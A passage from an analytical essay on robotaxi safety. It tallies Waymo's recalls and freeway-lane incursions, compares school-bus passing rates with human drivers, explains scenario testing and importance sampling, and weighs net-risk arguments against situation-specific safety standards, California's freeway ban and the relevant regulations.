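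Seven or eight of the entries were new to the public. Nine would be correct if Waymo had counted the traffic break and treated the three Burlingame cars as one incident. That seems unlikely, because Waymo counted five entries on one day in Phoenix as five events in its June filing, and Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the Burlingame entries as happening on separate occasions. The claim that most of the entries were unknown to the public is still right, though the DMV may have known of more cases than it announced.

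When two lists of failures overlap, the overlap can indicate how many cases are on neither. If one list has a cases, the other has b, and m cases are on both, then

total ≈ a × b / m

Suppose bus cameras record 20 violations and a company's own monitoring finds 30, with 15 on both lists. The estimated total is 40, and the two lists together contain 35 different cases, so about five are missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other, but conspicuous failures tend to end up on both, which makes the estimate too low. NHTSA could try this with Austin's camera footage and Waymo's logs, provided Waymo compiled its list without using the district's complaints.

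### Waymo's eight recalls

The June 2026 recall was Waymo's sixth, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, so the two in November bring the total to eight. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* lists the first three, and Rivers gives the size of the latest two.

In the table, "recognition" means the car failed to detect or correctly judge what was there, and "prediction" means it wrongly predicted what would happen next. "Priority" means it had the information but gave it too little weight, and "scope" means Waymo let it drive in conditions it could not handle. Waymo does not sort its recalls this way, so the last column is an interpretation.

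| Recall | Vehicles | Situation | Cause, as Waymo describes it | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | Wrong forecast of the towed vehicle's path | Prediction |
| June 2024 | 672 | Utility pole in an alley | Low damage score for the pole, and no hard edge on the map | Recognition |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Chains, gates and similar barriers | How the car detected the barrier or responded to it | Recognition, priority or both |
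| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | Car wrongly estimated that it was impeding a priority vehicle, then moved | Prediction and priority |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | Car slowed for deep water but did not stop | Priority and scope |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | Car missed the zone, gave priority to other hazards, or both | Recognition, priority or both |
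| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | Car did not properly recognise and avoid the closure | Recognition, possibly priority |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Police directing traffic by hand | Car drove on after losing sight of the officer | Memory of an instruction, closest to prediction |

The number of vehicles rises tenfold because the fleet grew, and it does not measure how serious each fault was. Four of the recalls (the pickup, the pole, the flood and the officer) each followed only one or two known events. On the first six official forms, the field for the cause is blank or marked "not reported", so the descriptions in the table come from other parts of the forms and from Waymo's public statements.

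Scope is the hardest category to apply, because one could blame almost any of these failures on letting the cars drive there at all. The flood recall is the clearest case. In its NHTSA filing, Waymo defines the defective product as its driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", so the defect includes the conditions in which Waymo allowed the cars to drive.

Better object detection would have done little to prevent at least four of the eight failures. The cars detected the towed pickup, the school buses, the floodwater and the officer, but responded wrongly. Tests that checked only whether the software detected objects would have missed all four failures.

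### Do robotaxis pass more school buses than people do?

Waymo says its cars do better than human drivers around stopped school buses, but it has not published the figures that would show this. When it announced the December 2025 recall, it cited a different measure, its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo says its safety board reviewed "information about rates of human drivers improperly passing school buses" before deciding on the recall, but it gives no rate for human drivers or its own cars.

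In recent years, the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, whose members run school transport for the states, has estimated that human drivers illegally pass school buses roughly 40 million times per US school year. It asks bus drivers to count passes on one day and scales up the result. A school year has 180 days, so this works out to about 13 million passes per 60 school days. Over the same weeks, roughly 280 million registered vehicles travel about 770 billion miles.

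Austin's school district counted 19 passes by Waymos over about 60 school days in autumn 2025. Suppose that Waymo had 200 cars in the city and that they drove three million miles in those weeks. Both numbers are assumptions for illustration, and so are the numbers of encounters in the last row:

| Passes divided by | Waymo in Austin | Human drivers nationally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.095 per car | 0.048 per vehicle | Waymo twice as bad |
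| Miles | 6.3 per million | 17 per million | Waymo almost two-thirds better |
| Stopped buses met | 3.8% if the cars met 500, 0.4% if they met 5,000 | 4.6% if each bus stops 10 vehicles a day, 0.8% if it stops 60 | Could go either way |

The same 19 violations make Waymo look worse than human drivers when divided by vehicles, but much better when divided by miles. Dividing by vehicles is unfair to a robotaxi because, in this example, it drives more than five times as far in a day as a private car. Dividing by miles probably makes it look better than it should, because a robotaxi does much of its driving in the evening and at weekends, when there are no school buses to pass. Comparing one city with the whole country adds further error to both rows.

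The last row shows the right measure, which is how likely a driver is to pass a stopped bus on meeting one. Calculating it requires the number of encounters, which is missing for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often its cars met stopped school buses, but the number is not public, and the national survey counts the vehicles that passed but not those that waited. An encounter should also count only if the vehicle could have passed the bus, which excludes a car stuck behind two others that have stopped.

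Austin could count how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped school bus, because every bus in the district has cameras. Someone could watch a random sample of stops and record every vehicle that faced the red lights, with or without a driver. By the rule of three, about 300 Waymo encounters without a pass would show that Waymo's rate was below 1%. With one pass in the sample, it would take about 475 encounters.

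A fair comparison of Waymos and human drivers needs a random sample of bus stops. The NTSB chose to investigate one stop in Austin because a Waymo had passed the bus there. Five human drivers also passed it, but nobody counted the drivers who stopped, so these numbers can't show whether people fail more often than Waymos.

### Scenario tests and simulation

These records all begin once the cars are on the road. Before a release, developers test the new software on a suite of scenarios. Each scenario specifies a road layout, the other road users and their movements, and what the car must do to pass the test. Engineers usually start from a template, such as a car merging in front of the robotaxi, and vary the speeds, the gap and the weather. Ten quantities with five values each produce nearly ten million versions, so engineers test only a selection.

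Different kinds of test reveal different failures. Replaying recorded sensor data through new software tests perception, but not how other road users would react to the car. A simulator that gives the planner a list of objects, as in the simulated roadworks, can include those reactions but can't test whether the car would detect the cones. A track test checks how the whole car handles real cones and water, but a team can run perhaps dozens of these a day, compared with millions of tests in simulation.

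Estimating a failure rate on the road from a test suite's results requires weighting each kind of scenario by how often it occurs. Suppose a suite has 500 merges and 500 floods, and the software fails 1% of the merges and 20% of the floods, or 10.5% of the suite. If the fleet meets 10,000 merges for every flood, the software will fail about 1% of these situations on the road, and nearly all the failures will be in merges.

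### Testing danger more often than it happens

Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual simulated drives. Engineers make dangerous events far more common in the simulator than they are in traffic, and then give each crash less weight to compensate:

estimated crash rate = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / n

Here n is the number of simulated drives, and y is 1 for a drive that ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight w is a drive's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulator.

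Say that another driver cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and that the software crashes in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is two crashes per million drives. Estimating it to within about 10% takes around 100 crashes, or 50 million ordinary simulated drives. If the simulator instead produces a cut-in on half of all drives, each of those drives gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 10,000 drives there will be about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimate is

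100 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 2 per million

The answer is the same with one five-thousandth of the work.

A crash rate estimated from simulated cut-ins is correct only if the engineers know how often cut-ins happen in real traffic. If they assume one drive in 10,000 and the true figure is one in 1,000, the real crash rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

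The method can also miss a danger that nobody thought to over-sample. Suppose the software has another fault, which causes a crash on one in a million drives without a cut-in and raises the true rate from two per million to three. There is a 99.5% chance that none of the test's 5,000 ordinary drives contains such a crash, in which case the estimate stays at two, a third too low. If one does occur, it has a weight of about 2 and pushes the estimate to around 200 per million, nearly 70 times the true rate.

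*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to traffic with many vehicles, where it is hard to know which of thousands of small decisions to make more dangerous. The researchers trained the simulated drivers around the test car to choose when to do something hazardous, using only safety-critical moments as training data. They then weighted the results to match normal traffic. They tested the method with a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, feeding simulated vehicles to its software as it drove. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

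The hazards in that study came from other vehicles' manoeuvres, so a robotaxi could do very well in such a test and still drive into a flood.

Several of the same researchers later built the simulated roundabout with realistic crash rates, and used similar ideas to both train and test driving software. In 2024 the University of Michigan's test facility, Mcity, proposed a two-part assessment for automated vehicles, with a "driver licensing test" of basic skills and a "driving intelligence test" in simulated traffic that over-samples dangerous situations. *TeraSim* (2025), from the same university, describes a simulator meant to uncover unsafe events that developers don't yet know about. These methods greatly reduce the testing needed to estimate risk in traffic that a simulator can reproduce. They help less with closed lanes or police officers' gestures, because there is little data on how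 often each layout or gesture occurs, and nobody can calculate the weights without it.

### Situations that are not in the suite

A scenario gets into a test suite because somebody imagined it, recorded it or programmed a simulator that could generate it. The suite can therefore measure how well the software handles known situations, but not how many others exist.

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), classifies scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. Developers have to change the design or restrict where the system may drive until the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable. They also have to search for unknown ones, for example by driving on varied roads, randomising simulations and studying incidents, until they have good evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. After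 release, they continue the search by monitoring cars in service. The standard leaves it to developers to justify the level of risk they accept.

Waymo's freeway recalls show how hard it is to tell when a known hazard has been fixed. Closures were a known hazard by April 2026, and Waymo presumably tested its June software on recordings of the 13 times its cars had entered them that spring. Cars with that software or a later version still entered closed lanes in October. Either the autumn closures differed in an important way or the June fix worked less well on the road than in testing.

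A test suite becomes less informative once engineers have used it to correct the software. Suppose the software passes 900 of 1,000 scenarios, and engineers work on the other 100 until it passes them all. The 100% score now shows mainly that they fixed the known failures. If the software then passes 184 of 200 new scenarios collected from the past month's driving on its first attempt, 92% is a much better estimate of how it handles unfamiliar scenarios. Once engineers have corrected the 16 failures, they need new scenarios to make another such estimate.

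Good's method for estimating unseen situations also works for unseen failures. If a log contains 200 failures and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind, the next failure has roughly a 15% chance of being a new kind. Developers could track whether that chance falls from one release to the next.

All of these estimates depend on somebody noticing the failures. A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't record a mistake, because its software treated the lane as open. Developers have to look for such cases using information the car didn't have. They could compare each car's recorded path with road agencies' closure schedules for the same night. This would find entries into closed lanes that nobody reported, but not those during emergency closures that were never scheduled.

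## Whether safer on average is safe enough

Even with a complete count of a fleet's failures, we would still have to decide how much those failures should matter. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, yet in 2026 they drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones 24 times. People who judge the cars by total injuries will tend to want more of them on the road, while those who judge them by how they handle each situation will want these failures fixed first.

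### The cost of waiting

The best-known argument for judging by the total comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND. They compared futures in which autonomous cars go on sale when they are slightly safer than people with futures in which regulators hold them back until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples:

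| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early example, the cars are about 90% safer than today's human drivers by 2035, because they improve as they drive more.

A rough version of the calculation shows where the difference comes from. For each year,

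lives saved = road deaths without the cars × share of miles they drive × reduction in deaths per mile

Introducing autonomous cars early would save an estimated 780,000 US lives by 2070, compared with about 400,000 if they were introduced late. These estimates assume that road deaths would otherwise stay at 37,000 a year, about the 2016 figure, and that the cars' share and safety rise linearly. RAND's totals are higher, partly because it assumes that people will travel more, but in both sets of estimates early introduction saves nearly twice as many lives.

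Only about 7% of the 780,000 come before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Most of the benefit comes decades later, because a car that goes on sale 20 years earlier is in much wider use by 2050. The argument therefore depends on whether holding the cars back delays their spread. In this rough version, a one-year delay to the whole rollout would lead to about 27,000 more deaths by 2070. Keeping one company off freeways while its cars drive everywhere else would delay the rollout by far less than a year.

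Kalra and Groves tried 500 scenarios, and introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long term in all of them. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) also accounts for changes in how much people travel and for whether cars already sold can be upgraded. The result still depends on the assumption that more driving makes the cars safer. That is reasonable for common situations, but a network learns very little about rare ones from ordinary driving. Kalra's husband co-founded the self-driving company Nuro, which RAND discloses, and RAND says he had no influence on the report.

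By this argument, Waymo's cars already belong on city streets, where their 82% reduction in injury crashes far exceeds RAND's 10%. A reader made the current version of the argument in a reply to Koopman's post on school buses, writing that most people commit several moving violations a day, so the better choice is whichever saves lives overall, even if the cars are less safe in a few rare situations.

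Robotaxis won't necessarily reduce total harm, though. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), written for a San Diego climate group, reports that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger on board. Even if Waymo drives two miles for every mile with a passenger, its injury-crash rate per passenger-carrying mile is 64% below the human benchmark, which also includes some empty taxi miles. But replacing bus trips with robotaxi trips could easily increase total harm, because buses and trains are much safer than cars.

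Waymo says it judges whether its software is ready to drive by its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It calls the crash record "retrospective validation" and doesn't treat a low crash rate as proof that its cars are safe enough. A safety case can also cover the next software release and new kinds of road, which have no crash record yet.

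### Children, road workers and a driver's licence

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman uses a hypothetical case to argue against relying on total deaths. US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school-zone crosswalk, hit by an autonomous car that was speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject such cars despite the 30,000 lives saved. He calls a pattern like this a "risk hot spot".

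The example is persuasive partly because the fault looks easy to fix. If engineers could make the cars stop at red lights, almost nobody would have to die, and even people who judge the cars only by total deaths would demand the fix. If nobody could fix the fault, rejecting the cars would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, and the choice would be much harder.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote another researcher's example in which autonomous vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The extra pedestrians die so that people in cars can be safer, which Koopman and Widen call risk transfer. They cite a 2020 European Commission report, under which no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

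Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, so its record shows no transfer of risk onto pedestrians in general. Road workers are a small part of that group, and nobody has published a separate injury-crash rate for them.

Koopman also points to how states treat human drivers. A person who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably lose their licence, even if they had never crashed. Koopman suggests something like a points system for autonomous vehicles, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating or avoid certain conditions.

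Human drivers make separate mistakes, but Waymo's cars share their faults, so a penalty that applies to the software makes sense, provided it depends on violations per encounter. In the three months to June 2026, Waymo's fleet drove as far as about 17,000 people typically do, and that many people would also commit many violations. If the penalty depended on total violations, a large fleet would lose its licence simply for driving more.

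Koopman proposes a list of minimum requirements instead of a single score. The cars should be at least as safe on average as human drivers in comparable vehicles, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, and obey road rules unless there is a good reason not to. They should also have no unresolved defect that would justify a recall. He doesn't ask for perfection, and he sees no reason to hold back a fleet that meets the first requirement just to get a better average. But a very good average can't make up for failing another requirement.

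This approach works only if regulators choose the groups and situations carefully. If a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers in each of 100 situations, and a regulator tests each one with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the fleet will wrongly appear less safe than human drivers in about five. A much safer fleet would set off fewer false alarms, but it could still be slightly worse than people in some situation that hardly ever injures anyone. Regulators would have to decide how much worse is too much, which requires some of the weighing that Koopman wants to avoid.

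Koopman also tends to combine the claim that hot spots are unacceptable with the prediction that the public won't accept them. The prediction may well be right, but people can reject a technology that would have saved many of their lives.

### Did the freeway ban prevent injuries?

Regulators seldom have to choose between allowing a whole fleet and banning it, because they can bar the cars from one kind of place. If the cars are more dangerous there than whatever would replace them, both ways of judging support a restriction. The two conflict when a restriction would cause more injuries than it prevents, which may be true of California's freeway ban.

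The DMV based its order on "recurring incursions" into construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", not on a crash rate, and said the incursions had continued after Waymo's corrective measures, CBS News reported. These are the kind of reasons Koopman gives, because they concern a particular group of people and a repeated failure. Waymo's overall crash rate per million miles was falling, according to a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data.

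To judge the ban by total harm, one has to compare the freeway trips it stopped with whatever replaced them. Over a given period, the ban prevents injuries if

E × q > M × (r − w)

where E is the number of closed-lane entries it prevents and q is the chance that an entry injures someone. M is the number of freeway miles Waymo would have driven, in millions, and w is its rate of other injury crashes on those miles. The injury-crash rate of whatever replaces them is r.

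Waymo's November recall lists eleven entries in the 40 days to November 9. Suppose that the ban would prevent as many over the next 40 days, that every rider switches to a human-driven car on the same freeways, and that r is 1 and w is 0.3 per million miles. These rates are invented. The chance of injury at which the ban breaks even then depends on how far Waymo would have driven:

| Freeway miles in 40 days | Break-even chance, any injury | Break-even chance, serious injuries only |
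|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 2 million | 13% | 0.7% |
| 5 million | 32% | 1.8% |

The last column assumes that anyone hit during an entry is seriously hurt, and that one in 18 other injury crashes is serious, the share in Waymo's human benchmark for city streets. The share is probably higher at freeway speeds, which would raise the break-even chance.

No injuries were recorded in the 24 known entries. If the entries were independent, the chance of injury per entry is very likely below 12%. If they happened at only ten separate closures and the cars at each behaved alike, that limit rises to about 26%. So at 5 million miles, the ban would almost certainly cause more injuries than it prevented, though most would be minor. If only serious injuries count, the ban could either raise or lower the total in all three rows.

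Of the quantities in this comparison, only the human crash rate on urban freeways has a published benchmark, and only for some states. The others are missing:

- **Waymo's freeway crash rate and mileage.** When it opened freeways to the public, Waymo cited "millions of miles" of freeway driving in tests, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. That is too vague for calculating a rate.
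- **Where the trips went.** Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could change routes, trip lengths and the cost compared with Uber or Lyft. Some riders will have switched to human drivers. Others will have stayed in a Waymo on city streets, where it may have more injury crashes per mile than on freeways. Many trips probably didn't change, since Hatlestad puts Waymo's average trip at about 3.9 miles.
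- **The chance that an entry hits a worker.** This depends on how often people are on foot in the closed lane, and on whether the car detects them soon enough to stop from freeway speed.

A ban can also affect the number of deaths for years afterwards. Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. In the rough model above, a 1% chance of delaying the whole US rollout by a year would add about 270 expected deaths by 2070. If a worker's death could cause such a delay, someone who cares only about total deaths might still support keeping the cars off freeways for a few months. But nobody knows how likely such a delay is, and Waymo kept expanding after the Cruise crash in 2023.

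The DMV's order was reasonable given what the agency knew. Waymo's earlier fix had failed, an entry could kill someone, and the cars could keep driving on other roads. Nobody can yet say whether the order reduced injuries.

### What the law requires

US defect law is much closer to judging each situation. NHTSA acts when it finds a "defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety". Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that the agency looks for a specific behaviour or design fault behind a pattern of incidents, and hasn't historically weighed it against the vehicle's overall safety record. Waymo's low crash rate therefore didn't remove the grounds for the school-bus recall.

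The same law does little about a high average crash rate. Koopman imagines a city full of autonomous cars that drive like an average 18-year-old. They would crash more than today's traffic, but there might be no particular fault for a recall to correct.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for the roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The Act also requires a vehicle to be able to drive with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Driving into a closed lane could therefore count against a vehicle even if it hit nobody.

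A careful and competent driver is sober and paying attention, so this standard demands more than average driving and is closer to Waymo's attentive-driver model. It is also harder to check, because no crash rate exists for such drivers. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reports that Waymo had hoped to open a full service in London by September 2026, but still lacks a permit and probably won't start before 2027.

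UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), both use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk, but only the EU rule ties that baseline to the system's operational design domain. This difference matters for a system that drives only on motorways, because human drivers crash less there and a comparison with all driving would be too easy to pass. According to the review, it is also unclear how either regulation would handle aspects of safety beyond net accident statistics.

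### How much safer people want the cars to be

A 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, cited by Koopman and Widen, found that people would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would find the risk broadly acceptable only if the cars were a hundred times as safe. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 5.6 times lower than the human benchmark, and its serious-injury rate is about 19 times lower. On these measures, Waymo meets the lower standard but falls well short of the higher one.

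If every crash counts regardless of blame, no robotaxi could achieve a hundredfold improvement through its own driving alone. At a hundredth of the human rate, a fleet would be involved in about one fatal crash every 4.5 billion miles. Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, apparently without being at fault in either. People who ask for a hundredfold improvement may mean only deaths the car causes, and Waymo's record is still too short to show whether it meets that standard.

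In a poll cited by the Teamsters (2026), four in five California voters supported requiring a human safety operator in self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles. The union is campaigning to protect drivers' jobs, and the question wasn't about robotaxis. Still, the result suggests that many people want somebody on board who can step in, whatever the crash statistics show.

Some demands on autonomous vehicles have nothing to do with their crash rates. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, once championed Waymo but has since warned the state that stalled robotaxis could block firefighters and ambulances in a real emergency. "Prove it before you deploy it," he said, according to Hatlestad. A lower injury-crash rate wouldn't address his concern, because a car can block a fire engine without hitting anyone.
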